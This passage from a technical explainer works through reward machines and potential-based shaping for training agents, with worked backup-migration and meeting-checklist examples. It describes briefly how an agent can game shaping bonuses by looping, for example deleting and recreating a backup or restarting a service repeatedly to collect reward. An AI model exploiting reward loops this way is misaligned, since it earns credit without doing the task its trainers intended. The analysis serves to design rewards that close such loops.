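| u₁ | | neither A nor B | u₀ | 0 |
| u₂ | migrated with a backup in place | D | end | 1 |
| u₃ | migrated without a backup | D | end | 0 |

Other events leave the machine in its current state with a reward of 0, and a rejected submission ends the rollout with 0. The two orders now give different rewards:

| Turn | Backup first | Machine state | Reward | Migration first | Machine state | Reward |
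|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes the backup | u₁ | 0 | migrates the schema | u₃ | 0 |
| 2 | migrates the schema | u₂ | 0 | makes the backup | u₃ | 0 |
| 3 | starts the service | u₂ | 0 | starts the service | u₃ | 0 |
| 4 | submits | end | 1 | submits | end | 0 |

On turn 4, both agents take the same action in the same workspace, but one gets 1 and the other gets 0.

The labels limit how finely the machine can track order. If one command makes the backup and then migrates, the checks run only after both steps, so the machine moves from u₀ to u₃ even though the agent followed the rule. To accept such a command, the trainer would have to log and label each step separately.

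### Why the workspace and the machine state are enough

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The reward above is not Markovian over the workspace, as turn 4 shows. It becomes Markovian if the state is the pair (s, u) of workspace and machine state.

The argument follows one turn. The environment draws the next workspace s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on the machine state. The labelling function then computes the events from s, a and s′ alone, and the machine moves to a single next state. Therefore

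p((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The reward δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) also depends only on the current pair (s, u), the action and the next workspace. Earlier turns matter only through u. The pairs are therefore the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, and any policy that acts on pairs has the same expected return in that process as in the original task.

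As a result, a trainer can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on the pairs of environment state and machine state, and the shaping theorem applies to potentials that depend on the machine state. The earlier construction for first-achievement bonuses, which added the set of milestones reached so far to the state, is a special case with one machine state for each possible set.

The argument assumes that the workspace is already Markovian and that the labels are correct. The policy also needs access to the machine state, because the best action in the same workspace may depend on what happened earlier. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a finite reward machine can express exactly those dependences on history that a finite set of regular expressions can describe. Because its memory is finite, the machine can't count without a limit, and even limited counts add states.

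The argument also doesn't address sparse rewards. The machine for the backup rule gives a reward only after an accepted submission, so a group of rollouts that all fail provides no learning signal.

### Shaping over machine states

Even with a reward machine, an agent can repeatedly collect a fixed reward for a transition, such as 1/3 for moving from u₀ to u₁. The machine returns to u₀ when the agent deletes the backup, so an agent that keeps creating and deleting it receives 1/3 each time, just as an agent could earn repeated bonuses by restarting the service. A potential over the machine states prevents this loop.

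Toro Icarte and colleagues compute such a potential automatically. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which each set of events is an action that always works, and solve it by value iteration, which repeats the following update until the values stop changing:

v(u) = max_σ [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

With γ = 0.9, the backup machine has v(u₂) = 1, v(u₁) = 0.9 and v(u₀) = 0.81, while v(u₃) and the value of the end state are 0. Toro Icarte and colleagues then set the potential to the negative of the value, Φ(s, u) = −v(u). Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, who train agents from images, use the positive value instead. The sign makes a large difference to the reward on individual turns:

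| What happens on the turn | Reward with Φ = −v | Reward with Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|
| stays in u₀ | +0.081 | −0.081 |
| makes the backup (u₀ to u₁) | 0 | 0 |
| migrates without a backup (u₀ to u₃) | +0.81 | −0.81 |
| submits accepted work from u₂, including the machine's reward of 1 | 2 | 0 |

The best policy is the same with either sign, but with the negative sign, breaking the rule gives the agent 0.81 at once and making the backup gives nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues report the same effect in their main example, where an agent must fetch and deliver coffee in a grid-world office without stepping on decorations. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and gives a reward of 0.9 or 1.0. They can't avoid this by giving bad endings a lower potential, because the shaping theorem requires all terminal potentials to be equal. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, a similar immediate reward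 for stepping into lava made early failures more common.

Toro Icarte and colleagues say the negative potentials encourage progress, because waiting gives 0.09 before the agent has the coffee and 0.1 afterwards. Another possible explanation is that they offset the learners' high starting estimates. Each action starts with an estimated value of 2, although delivering the coffee gives only 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, potentials of −0.9 and −1 have the same effect as lowering these estimates to 1.1 and 1.0, much closer to the true values. Positive potentials of the same size would have raised them to 2.9 and 3. Shaping sped up Q-learning on their two grid worlds, but in a simulation with moving balls, where the agents used neural networks, it made every method worse when one agent learned ten tasks.

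Language-agent training usually has γ = 1, which causes a different problem. Value iteration with γ = 1 gives u₀, u₁ and u₂ the same value, 1, so the potential does not reward progress between them. Parac and Ardon use a separate, smaller discount for the machine, because one machine transition can take many of the agent's steps. Their update also discounts the reward itself:

v(u) = max over transitions of γ_RM (r + v(u′))

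With γ_RM = 0.9, the values are 0.729 for u₀, 0.81 for u₁, 0.9 for u₂ and 0 for u₃. A trainer can use them as potentials and still add up rewards without a discount:

| Turn | Backup first: shaping | Machine's reward | Migration first: shaping | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.081 | 0 | −0.729 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.900 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.729 | 1 | −0.729 | 0 |

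The shaping rewards add up to −Φ(u₀) in both rollouts, so only the machine's own reward determines which order is better. Creating the backup now gives +0.081, and deleting it gives −0.081.

With return-to-go credit, the potential is only a baseline, but it changes which turns are penalized. In the migration-first rollout, the turn that broke the rule gets −0.729 and the other three get 0. Without shaping, all four would get 0.

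Value iteration assumes that the agent can bring about any event, so these values overstate the agent's chances and make the credit noisier. The trainer can multiply all the values by a constant so that v(u₀) matches the policy's actual success rate. The guarantee holds for any such constant.

### Learning from machine states the agent was not in

The machine can also produce extra training data. After each turn, the trainer has a record of what the action did to the workspace and which events it caused. It can use this to compute what the reward and next machine state would have been if the machine had started the turn in any of its other states. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these examples counterfactual experiences.

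In the migration-first rollout, the agent submits accepted work from u₃ and gets 0. If we relabel the same turn as though the machine had been in u₂, the reward is 1. The agent can then learn that submitting this workspace is valuable when the backup came first, even though it has never followed that rule. Because the machine has four non-terminal states, relabelling gives four examples per turn instead of one.

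This method requires off-policy learning, which can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another. Q-learning qualifies because its update uses an action's result regardless of which policy chose the action. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with counterfactual experiences still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof works because each relabelled example follows the environment's true transition probabilities.

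GRPO and similar policy-gradient methods, which are common in language-agent training, estimate their updates from actions that the current policy has just sampled. To reuse the submission from u₃ as an example from u₂, the trainer would have to weight it by

π(submit | s, u₂) / π(submit | s, u₃)

For an earlier turn, the ratios of all later turns multiply together. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight after 50 turns is about 117, so a few relabelled rollouts would dominate the update. A language agent also reads a transcript that records the true order of events, so the trainer would have to rewrite that transcript before the relabelled turn made sense.

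Counterfactual experiences can produce large gains where they apply. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks, a simulated two-legged robot runs back and forth between two points. With counterfactual experiences, the robot completed nine laps on average by the end of training. Without them, its policy was no better than random movement after 30 million steps. The method helps when the agent completes one stage by accident while attempting another. Results were unreliable on a task where the robot had to pass five points in a row and got a reward only at the last.

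The extra updates also take time. In the office, training on a single task took 11.9 seconds instead of 2.5.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a method that trains a separate policy for each machine transition and rewards it for completing that transition quickly. This method often learned faster at first but then settled on worse policies. In the office, it goes to the nearest coffee station even when another one makes the whole trip shorter. An agent that gets credit only for its next milestone can make the same mistake, for example by writing the backup to the nearest disk and leaving too little space for the migration.

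### Wrong events and noisy rewards

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the labelling function is always correct, and they list noisy labels as an open problem. Labelling errors matter more with a reward machine than with a current-state potential. If the schema check passes by mistake on one turn, a current-state potential loses the false gain on the next turn, but the reward machine moves to u₃ and stays there. If the check passes wrongly on 2% of turns and the agent works for ten turns before it makes the backup, the machine ends up in u₃ by mistake in 18% of rollouts.

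Parac and Ardon address this by replacing the single machine state with a belief, a probability for each state. The update combines the machine's transitions with the error rates of the labels and with the chance of each event in each state. Suppose that in u₀ the agent really migrates on 1% of turns. The check passes 98% of the time after a real migration and 2% of the time otherwise. When it passes, the probability that the schema has changed is

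(0.01 × 0.98) / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.33

The belief becomes 33% u₃ and 67% u₀, assuming the agent makes no backup in the meantime. If the check fails on the next turn, the probability of u₃ falls to about 1%.

The reward for a turn is then the change in the expected total reward that the machine has given so far. These changes also telescope, so if later labels contradict a milestone, the agent loses most of the reward it received for that milestone.

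In their experiments, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, labelled the events. The belief mattered most in a simulated robot workshop, where the labels were least reliable. The table shows success rates averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Labels treated as correct | Belief over machine states | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| open a drawer and a window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
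| close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| put a cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The model often misjudged whether the drawer and window were closed, so using the belief did not solve the locking task. The method also needs the error rate of every label, which Parac and Ardon estimated by comparing labels with the true values in recorded episodes.

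Rewards can also be noisy, for example when a judge model gives the same accepted submission 0.9 on one call and 1.1 on another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) define a machine whose transitions draw their rewards from fixed distributions. They prove that two such machines have the same optimal policy if their expected rewards agree on every sequence of events. Judge scores that vary around the right value therefore leave the best policy unchanged, but scores that are too high on average for one transition can change it. The result does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which amplifies noise when every rollout in a group fails.

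Noisy rewards cause more trouble when an algorithm has to infer the machine from observed rewards. An algorithm that expects exact rewards keeps adding machine states to explain the random variation. Corazza and colleagues instead accept any reward within a known distance of its expected value and search for the smallest machine that fits. Their algorithm learned the best policy on a mining task and a farming task, while an earlier method that expects exact rewards timed out on both. They also tried averaging out the noise by replaying each sequence of actions several times, but this stalled on the farming task because the same sequence seldom recurred. Averaging would be even harder with language agents, which rarely produce the same rollout twice. A trainer who writes the machine by hand doesn't have to infer it from noisy rewards.

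### Writing the machine

One way to obtain a machine is to write the rule as a formula and translate it. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order, in which X φ means that φ holds on the next turn, and φ U ψ means that φ holds on every turn until ψ does. An obvious formula for the backup rule is

(¬B) U A

It requires the old schema to stay in place until a backup exists. But an agent that makes the backup, deletes it and then migrates also satisfies this formula, while the machine above would send it to u₃. A formula that matches the machine is

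(¬B) U (A ∧ ¬B ∧ X B)

This formula requires a backup to exist on the turn just before the schema changes. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe programs that translate such formulas into reward machines.

Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, note that the translation can take a lot of computation, so practical examples are usually simple. They propose skipping it and tracking whether each part of the formula is already true, already false or still open. In the formula that matches the machine, the backup rule stays open until the schema changes. They present the method as a basis for future work and don't test whether it improves training.

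A language model can also write the machine from a task description. Parac and Ardon gave a 31-billion-parameter model descriptions such as "pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball" and had it define the events and then the machine. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine behaved the same as one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. When given the expert's events, the model wrote a correct machine every time. But the agents trained with expert-written events and machines, so the experiments tested the writing and the training separately.

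With those machines, agents scored between 0.53 and 1.00 on 12 tasks in three simulated environments. The best method without a machine scored lower on every task, between 0 and 0.73. Two of the comparison methods used a vision-language model to judge the whole task from images.

A smaller test shows why memory helps. For the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", Parac and Ardon compared the model's progress estimates with the true order of the images. The rank correlation was 0.54 when the model judged the whole task, 0.88 when objects turned yellow after a visit, and 0.99 when they split the episode at the completed subgoal. The yellow marks make the history visible in the current state, and splitting the episode separates the stages of the task as the machine state would.

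Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, use a language model's knowledge of order without building a machine. The model lists subgoals in sequence and writes a function that maps each state to a stage k. The potential at step t of an episode with at most T steps is

Φ(s, t) = −(t/T) · (1/k)

With a discount close enough to 1, a step that doesn't reach a later stage always gets a negative shaping reward, so the agent isn't rewarded for waiting, as it can be with other negative potentials. The method can't enforce the backup rule because the stage depends only on the current state, and both orders end in the same workspace. The formula also doesn't set the potential to zero at the end, which leaves partial credit for the stage reached and a penalty for longer episodes. Gu and colleagues claim that their method preserves the optimal policy, but the nonzero final potential breaks the condition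 for that guarantee.

Their agents learned from recorded episodes. On two grid worlds, every method found the shortest path, but STO-RL needed fewer training steps. In a U-shaped maze, STO-RL succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 47% for the best alternative. In a larger maze, it succeeded in 55%, slightly below the 58% for an agent that imitated the recordings using the same subgoals.

Dewidar and Umili (2025) show in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* that a neural network can learn the events and the reward machine together from observed rewards. On navigation tasks, their agents generally did better than agents with a recurrent network as memory, especially when the task included items to avoid. But the method needs rewards that already depend on history, so it can't learn the backup rule if the verifier never enforces it.

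The agents in all these experiments moved through grids, mazes or simulated physical environments. None was a language agent that edits files and runs commands, so the results are not direct evidence that reward machines help on long software tasks. Some events may be easier to label in software tasks, since a program can check a database schema exactly, whereas a vision model must judge from an image whether a drawer is closed. Other events, such as asking the owner for permission, may appear only in the text of the transcript.

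## How large does a reward machine get for checklists and counts?

The machine for the backup rule needed four non-terminal states to enforce the order of two milestones. An office or software task can have ten or twenty milestones, and a reward machine that tracks all of them can grow very large. Its size depends mainly on how many orders the task allows.

### One state for each possible stage

Suppose a checklist has ten items, finished items stay finished, and the trainer gives 1/10 for each. The machine has to record which items are done, because only new ones earn reward. If the order is fixed, the finished items are always the first k, so the machine needs 11 states, one for each k from 0 to 10. If the agent may work in any order, the machine needs one state for each subset of the items, or 2^10 = 1,024 states. If the items form five independent pairs, each with a fixed inner order,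 every pair has three possible stages (nothing done, first item done, both done), so the machine needs 3^5 = 243 states.

In all of these cases, the machine needs one state for each closed set of items, meaning a set that includes the prerequisites of every item in it. For example, if one item has to come first and the other nine can follow in any order, the machine needs 1 + 2^9 = 513 states.

No smaller machine works, even if the only reward comes when the whole checklist is complete. Suppose one closed set contains an item x that a second closed set lacks. If the agent starts from the first set and finishes the missing items, the checklist is complete. The same actions starting from the second set leave x undone. The machine must give the reward only in the first case, so the two sets need different states.

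A reward machine needs far more states if it keeps a separate one for every sequence in which the agent could have completed items. Ten unordered items then give 9,864,101 states. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of growth in a grid world where an agent collects boxes and delivers them one at a time. An ordinary reward machine, translated from a short task description, kept different completion orders apart and exceeded the available memory with more than five boxes. The paper's "agenda" version merges states that have the same work left to do.

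Running the machine doesn't require listing its states, since ten bits record which items are done. The number of states matters when someone checks the machine by hand, computes a potential by value iteration, or generates counterfactual experiences for every state after each turn. Levina and colleagues found that the running time of counterfactual methods grew exponentially with the number of subtasks. They also point out that some counterfactual experiences are wrong. Once the agent has collected a box, a later visit to its cell can't show what would have happened if the box were still there. An invoice the agent has already paid causes the same problem.

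Their own algorithm learns one policy for reaching each box and separately estimates which box to fetch next. Its running time grew linearly, and it found an optimal policy with eight boxes, a size at which the method that had learned fastest with two boxes failed. The algorithm relies on Q-learning, though, so it doesn't carry over directly to GRPO.

### When the rewards add up

The trainer can avoid writing 1,024 states if the reward for each item doesn't depend on the other items. Ten two-state machines run side by side, one per item, and each gives 1/10 when its item changes from open to done. Together they can still be in 1,024 combinations of states, but the trainer writes only 20, and the total reward on every turn is the same as with the large machine. Five ordered pairs need five three-state machines, or 15 states instead of 243.

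A single potential does the same job:

Φ = (items done) / 10

If the workspace shows which items are done, the trainer can count them with state checks and doesn't need a reward machine. Otherwise, the two-state machines record which items are done.

Parac and Ardon have a language model write independent machines for the parts of a task, then combine them into one. The size of the full combined machine is the product of the sizes of its parts, so building it is worthwhile only if the reward depends on how the parts combine.

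### Rewards that depend on combinations

Ten separate two-state machines can't give a bonus for completing all ten items, because each tracks only its own item. The smallest fix is to add another two-state machine, which takes the states of the other ten as input and gives the bonus on the turn when all of them are done. This brings the total to 22 states. With a potential, the trainer can add the bonus to Φ when the count reaches 10.

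Separate machines also fail when items exclude each other. Suppose the agent should either refund a customer or send a replacement, but not both. Two separate machines would reward both actions. Merging the two items into one machine with four states fixes this: neither, refunded, replaced and both. Entering "refunded" or "replaced" gives 1/10, and entering "both" takes it back. The other eight items keep their own machines, so the total is still 20 states. If the second action should earn nothing instead, the merged machine needs only two states, because it only has to record that one of the actions has happened.

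A penalty can also depend on a combination of items. It may be acceptable to switch off an audit log during maintenance or to give a contractor administrator rights, but it may not be acceptable to do both at once. The trainer keeps the ten item machines and adds a four-state machine for this pair, which gives the penalty when both conditions hold. A penalty that depends on k items needs at most 2^k states, and penalties can share items because the rewards still add up. Even if each of the 45 pairs among ten items had its own penalty, the trainer would need only 45 × 4 + 20 = 200 states. There is no saving when a single penalty depends on the exact combination of all ten items.

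A small machine makes the reward simpler for the trainer to compute, but the policy still has to know just as much about the task. Levina and colleagues describe a delivery machine that has two non-terminal states regardless of the number of boxes. An agent can't learn from it directly, because one machine state covers several stages of the task and the agent would keep overwriting what it had learned about each stage.

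### Alternative routes

The rule about closed sets assumes that each item has one fixed list of prerequisites. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) studies a crafting game where this isn't true. The agent can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed, and building uses up the materials. The paper specifies what each action requires and changes, computes every partially ordered plan that reaches the goal, and combines the plans into one machine. The machine's states are sequences of inventories, so collecting the same materials in a different order leads to a different state. For the bridge, the machine has nine states including the final one, but seven would be enough if equal inventories shared a state.

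Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from a single plan. In three tasks on ten maps each, agents trained with all plans earned more reward but took longer to learn. On one map, where the agent needed either gold or a gem, the agent with all plans and the agent with only the gem plan both finished in 60 steps. The agent with only the rope-bridge plan took 63, and the one with only the iron-bridge plan still couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps.

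A checklist that allows only one route can therefore do more harm than a large one. But in the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions. For many tasks, it is simpler to reward only the results that all routes share, such as the finished bridge.

### Counting events and counting distinct objects

"Send at least three reminders" needs four states, for 0, 1, 2 and at least 3 reminders sent. "Send exactly three" needs a fifth state, for more than 3.

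"Process 20 distinct invoices" needs a much larger machine. A machine that only counts to 20 has 21 states, but it would give full reward to an agent that processed the same invoice 20 times. To recognise a repeat, the machine has to record which invoices are done, which takes one state for each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets of the 20 invoices.

If the database marks each invoice as processed, none of this is necessary, because a query returns the number of processed invoices and the potential is that number divided by 20. If the only evidence is a log of the agent's actions, 20 two-state machines provide the memory, with 40 states in total. The labelling function could also keep a list of processed invoices and report an event only for a new one. The 21-state counter would then work, but the labelling function would hold the same 20 bits of memory.

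### Quantifiers over objects

Writing 20 copies of a machine is tedious, and the number of invoices can change from task to task. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) proposes first-order reward machines, whose transitions can refer to all objects of a kind or to any one of them. A single transition can require every invoice to be processed, however many there are, so the machine doesn't need a state for each of the million subsets of 20 invoices.

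To evaluate such a transition, the machine keeps a buffer of all events since it entered its current state. An "all" condition is true once the buffer contains every object of that kind, and an "any" condition is true if the latest event involves an object of that kind. The machine empties the buffer when it changes state.

Suppose an office agent must get a budget approved before it processes any invoices. An invoice processed too early doesn't count, so the agent has to process it again. If the accounting system doesn't allow that, the machine can never reach its final state. The buffer also keeps an invoice after the agent reverses the payment, so the rule is a first-achievement rule.

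The shorter description doesn't reduce the memory the task requires. Ardon and colleagues add one bit per object to what the agent observes, so the bits for 20 invoices still have over a million possible combinations.

Their experiments used a grid with coloured checkpoints, and a logic-learning program inferred the machines from records of past episodes. The times below are for the program run that found the correct machine:

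| Task | Ordinary reward machine | First-order reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| all yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| any green checkpoint except one, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| any blue, then all yellow, then checkpoint 7, then the goal | none within an hour | 12.8 s |

The advantage nearly disappeared on the second task, where both machines had the same number of states. The machine for two yellow checkpoints also worked for four and six, and reusing it with its trained policies sped up learning. The speedup required a separate policy for each machine state, since a single policy for the whole machine didn't transfer.

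Levina and colleagues object that a first-order machine has one state for any unordered set of subtasks, so the agent gets no guidance while completing them. Ardon and colleagues use the distance to the machine's final state as a potential, and that distance stays the same while the agent visits the first five of six checkpoints. A trainer could fix this by adding the fraction of required objects already in the buffer to the potential, scaled so that leaving the state doesn't lower the total.

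### Machines with counters or a stack

Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested extending reward machines to richer grammars than a finite-state machine can describe. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding counters, which are whole numbers that never fall below zero. Each transition can test whether a counter is zero and add or subtract a fixed amount. To require 300 reminders, the machine sets its counter to 300 at the start, subtracts 1 per reminder and gives the reward when the counter reaches zero. An ordinary machine would need 301 states, but the counting machine has the same few states however many reminders are required.

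Counters can also compare two amounts that nobody knows in advance. In one task, an agent in a grid-world office collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee per letter, then delivers everything. The counting machine for this task has three non-terminal states and two counters. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counts, so its designer has to fix a maximum count beforehand.

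In another task, the agent had to visit one symbol as many times as it had visited an earlier one. Bester and colleagues trained one counting machine for all lengths, but they needed a separate ordinary machine and policy for each length. The counting machine needed fewer training steps, partly because the ordinary machines had to learn related tasks separately.

The policy has to take the counter values into account. A counter that rises by at most 1 per turn has 61 possible values in a 60-turn rollout, and two such counters have 3,721 combinations. The counterfactual version of the algorithm updates its estimates for every combination after every step, although the trainer can limit these updates to values that have occurred.

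Adding counters also makes the machine harder to check. For an ordinary reward machine, a graph search can determine whether some sequence of events leads to the final reward. With two or more counters, no general procedure can decide this, because two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. A turn limit makes it decidable again, but only by searching all the counter values that the limit allows.

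Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack instead, a list in which the machine can change only the top entry. A stack suits tasks in which the agent has to undo its steps in reverse order, such as restarting services, beginning with the last one it stopped. Counters can encode the whole sequence as a number, but Varricchione and colleagues prove that, for one task of this kind, the possible counter values grow at least exponentially with episode length.

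In a test of this, an agent had to find a treasure in a maze and return along its own path. A policy that saw only the top of the stack learned the task in all three mazes, up to 20 × 20 cells. With counters, plain Q-learning succeeded only in the 5 × 5 maze, and the counterfactual version never succeeded. On a task that needs only a count, the counterfactual counting agent did about as well as the stack agent.

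| Construction | What it can express | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward machine | Orders and counts with a fixed maximum | A state for every relevant history |
| Sum of small machines | Rewards that depend on a few items at a time | No saving if a reward depends on all items in an arbitrary way |
| First-order machine | "All" and "any" over objects of a kind | One bit per object in the agent's observation |
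| Machine with counters | Equal or unlimited counts; any program with two counters | Counter values in the agent's state; no general method of analysis |
| Machine with a stack | Reversed and nested sequences | A policy that sees the whole stack can be exponentially large |

As with the earlier reward-machine experiments, none of these trained a language agent.

### An office checklist, written out

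Suppose an agent preparing a meeting must book a room, send the invitation, upload the agenda and order catering. It can send the invitation only after booking the room, but it can do the other two items at any time. The room and invitation together have three closed sets (neither done, only the room booked, or both done), and each of the other items is either done or not done, so the full machine has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 non-terminal states.

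The trainer can write it as three small machines. After each turn, state checks determine whether a room booking, an agenda and a catering order currently exist, and the mail log shows whether an invitation went out on that turn.

| State | Meaning | Events on the turn | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | no room | room booked | p₁ |
| p₁ | room booked, no valid invitation | room still booked, invitation sent | p₂ |
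| p₁ | | no room | p₀ |
| p₂ | room booked, valid invitation | no room | p₀ |
| g₀ | no agenda | agenda exists | g₁ |
| g₁ | agenda uploaded | no agenda | g₀ |
| k₀ | no catering | order exists | k₁ |
| k₁ | catering ordered | no order | k₀ |

Other events leave the state unchanged. An invitation sent from p₀ doesn't count, but the agent can send another after booking a room. As with the backup rule, an invitation sent by the same command that books the room doesn't count.

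The potential is the number of valid items divided by 4. Its value in each of the 12 states is:

| | g₀, k₀ | g₁, k₀ | g₀, k₁ | g₁, k₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| p₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| p₂ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Submission ends the rollout. It gives an outcome reward of 1 if the machine is in (p₂, g₁, k₁) and the verifier accepts the work, and 0 otherwise. The terminal potential is zero.

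Cancelling the room moves the pair from p₂ to p₀ and so removes two items, because the invitation now names a room that the agent no longer has. With γ = 1, a rollout that includes such a change looks like this:

| Turn | Action | Machine state afterwards | Φ | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends an invitation without a room | p₀, g₀, k₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | books a room | p₁, g₀, k₀ | 1/4 | +1/4 |
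| 3 | sends the invitation | p₂, g₀, k₀ | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 4 | orders catering | p₂, g₀, k₁ | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| 5 | cancels the room, which is too small | p₀, g₀, k₁ | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| 6 | books a larger room | p₁, g₀, k₁ | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 7 | uploads the agenda | p₁, g₁, k₁ | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| 8 | sends a new invitation | p₂, g₁, k₁ | 1 | +1/4 |
| 9 | submits | end | 0 | −1 |

The shaping rewards add up to zero, as they did in the migration.

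The machine stays at 12 states because losing an item also cancels whatever depended on it, which leaves a closed set. A trainer might want the old invitation to become valid again if the agent rebooks the same room. The room and invitation pair would then need a fourth state, "invitation sent, room cancelled", and the machine would need an event that identifies the room. This would give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, one for every subset of the four items.

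## Which guarantees survive when the state is a transcript?

The machine for the meeting checklist has 12 states, but the agent that prepares the meeting doesn't act on them. It chooses each turn from its transcript. The shaping theorem assumes states that the policy can see and the process may visit again. A transcript only grows. After turn t it is

hₜ = (hₜ₋₁, aₜ, xₜ)

where aₜ is the model's turn and xₜ is the tool's reply. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, use this definition for agents whose own actions determine what enters their context. Each transcript is longer than the one before, so none can occur twice in a rollout.

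The workspace can still loop. Stopping and restarting a service returns the workspace to its earlier state but adds two turns to the transcript. The agent also sees only part of the workspace, through what its tools print. If a backup command runs out of disk space, writes an empty file and prints nothing, the transcript is the same as after a successful backup, although a good state check would tell the two cases apart.

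### On transcripts, every extra reward is a potential difference

Suppose a trainer adds a reward fₜ on each turn, by any rule that depends only on the transcript so far. Take γ = 1 and define Φ(hₜ) as the sum of these extra rewards up to turn t. A transcript contains its whole past, so this sum is a function of the transcript, and

Φ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁) = fₜ

Every such reward is therefore a potential difference. That includes the bonus of 1/3 for each service start, which let an agent collect 10 by restarting the service 30 times. On the workspace, no potential can produce this bonus, because Φ would have to be higher after a loop than before it, even though the state is the same. On transcripts, Φ can be one third of the number of starts so far. The only remaining protection is the zero terminal potential, which subtracts the 10 on the last turn. Calling a transcript reward "potential-based"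 is therefore no evidence that it is safe unless the final potential is zero.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a frozen copy of the policy read written advice for the task after a rollout and score how likely it finds each token the agent wrote. The trainer subtracts the step's average score and rescales the result, so the token rewards in each step add up to zero. Their running sum therefore starts and ends at zero, and the rewards can be written as differences in a potential. Zhang and colleagues call this an algebraic representation and note that policy invariance would require a fixed Markov potential.

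If three tokens have log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3, subtracting their average of −2 gives rewards of +1, 0 and −1 before rescaling. If the third token's log-probability were −6 instead, the average would be −3 and the first token's reward would be +2. The "potential" after the first token depends on a token the agent had not yet written, so it isn't a valid baseline. The method also uses these rewards to vary the update strength from token to token, so they affect training even though they cancel in the total.

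### The same shift for every policy

The Bellman argument for the theorem needs states that the policy can see, but the sum over a rollout doesn't. Let w₀, w₁, …, w_T be the workspaces of one rollout, and let Φ be a fixed potential on workspaces with Φ(w_T) set to zero. The discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(w₀) in every rollout. Averaging over the rollouts of any policy π gives

J_shaped(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(w₀)]

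where J is the expected return. The environment chooses w₀ before the agent acts, so the last term is the same for all policies. The derivation never uses what the policy reads. It holds for a model that reads the whole transcript, for one that reads the last 8,000 tokens and for one that reads only the latest tool output. Among all policies with a given kind of memory, the best one remains the best.

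Khabibullaev and Dandekar make this argument for their grid-world agents. They keep the ordinary potential at the time limit, so shaping can still change the difference between two policies' returns by up to 2γ³²⁴ times the largest potential (about 8% of it).

With return-to-go credit, Φ(wₜ) is still only a baseline, even if the model never learns its value. In group-relative training, if the environment draws a different starting workspace for each rollout in a group, the trainer should add Φ(w₀) back to each rollout's total reward. Otherwise, differences in the starting workspace will look like differences in performance.

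A potential can also depend on the whole history, as it does when a judge reads the transcript or a reward machine tracks past events. Wu and colleagues give the result for any bounded potential Φₜ(h) that is zero after the last turn H. With discount β in both the shaping reward and the return, the best achievable values satisfy

Q_shaped(h, a) = β^(H−t) Q_outcome(h, a) − Φₜ(h)

Both β^(H−t) and Φₜ(h) are the same for every action available after transcript h, so the best actions don't change.

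This version counts the outcome reward as arriving at turn H, even if the agent finishes earlier. Discounting from the actual submission turn gives a different objective. With β = 0.95, a 50% chance of success 10 turns from now is worth 0.30 and an 80% chance 30 turns from now is worth 0.17, so this objective favors submitting the weaker work. Shaping doesn't cause that preference and can't remove it, but setting β = 1 removes it.

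Potentials on histories predate language agents. In 2016 Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko extended potential-based shaping to planning in partially observed problems, using potentials on beliefs about the hidden state. The agent computes its belief from its past actions and observations, so a potential on beliefs is a special case of a potential on histories.

Wu and colleagues also show that an imperfect process reward leaves the best action unchanged if it changes every action's best achievable return by less than half the gap between the best action and the others. When a trainer keeps 0.25 times the final potential as partial credit, as Hu and colleagues do, each return rises by between 0 and 0.25. An action that raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points over the alternatives therefore remains best, but if its advantage is smaller, another action can become best.

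### Same best policy, different training result

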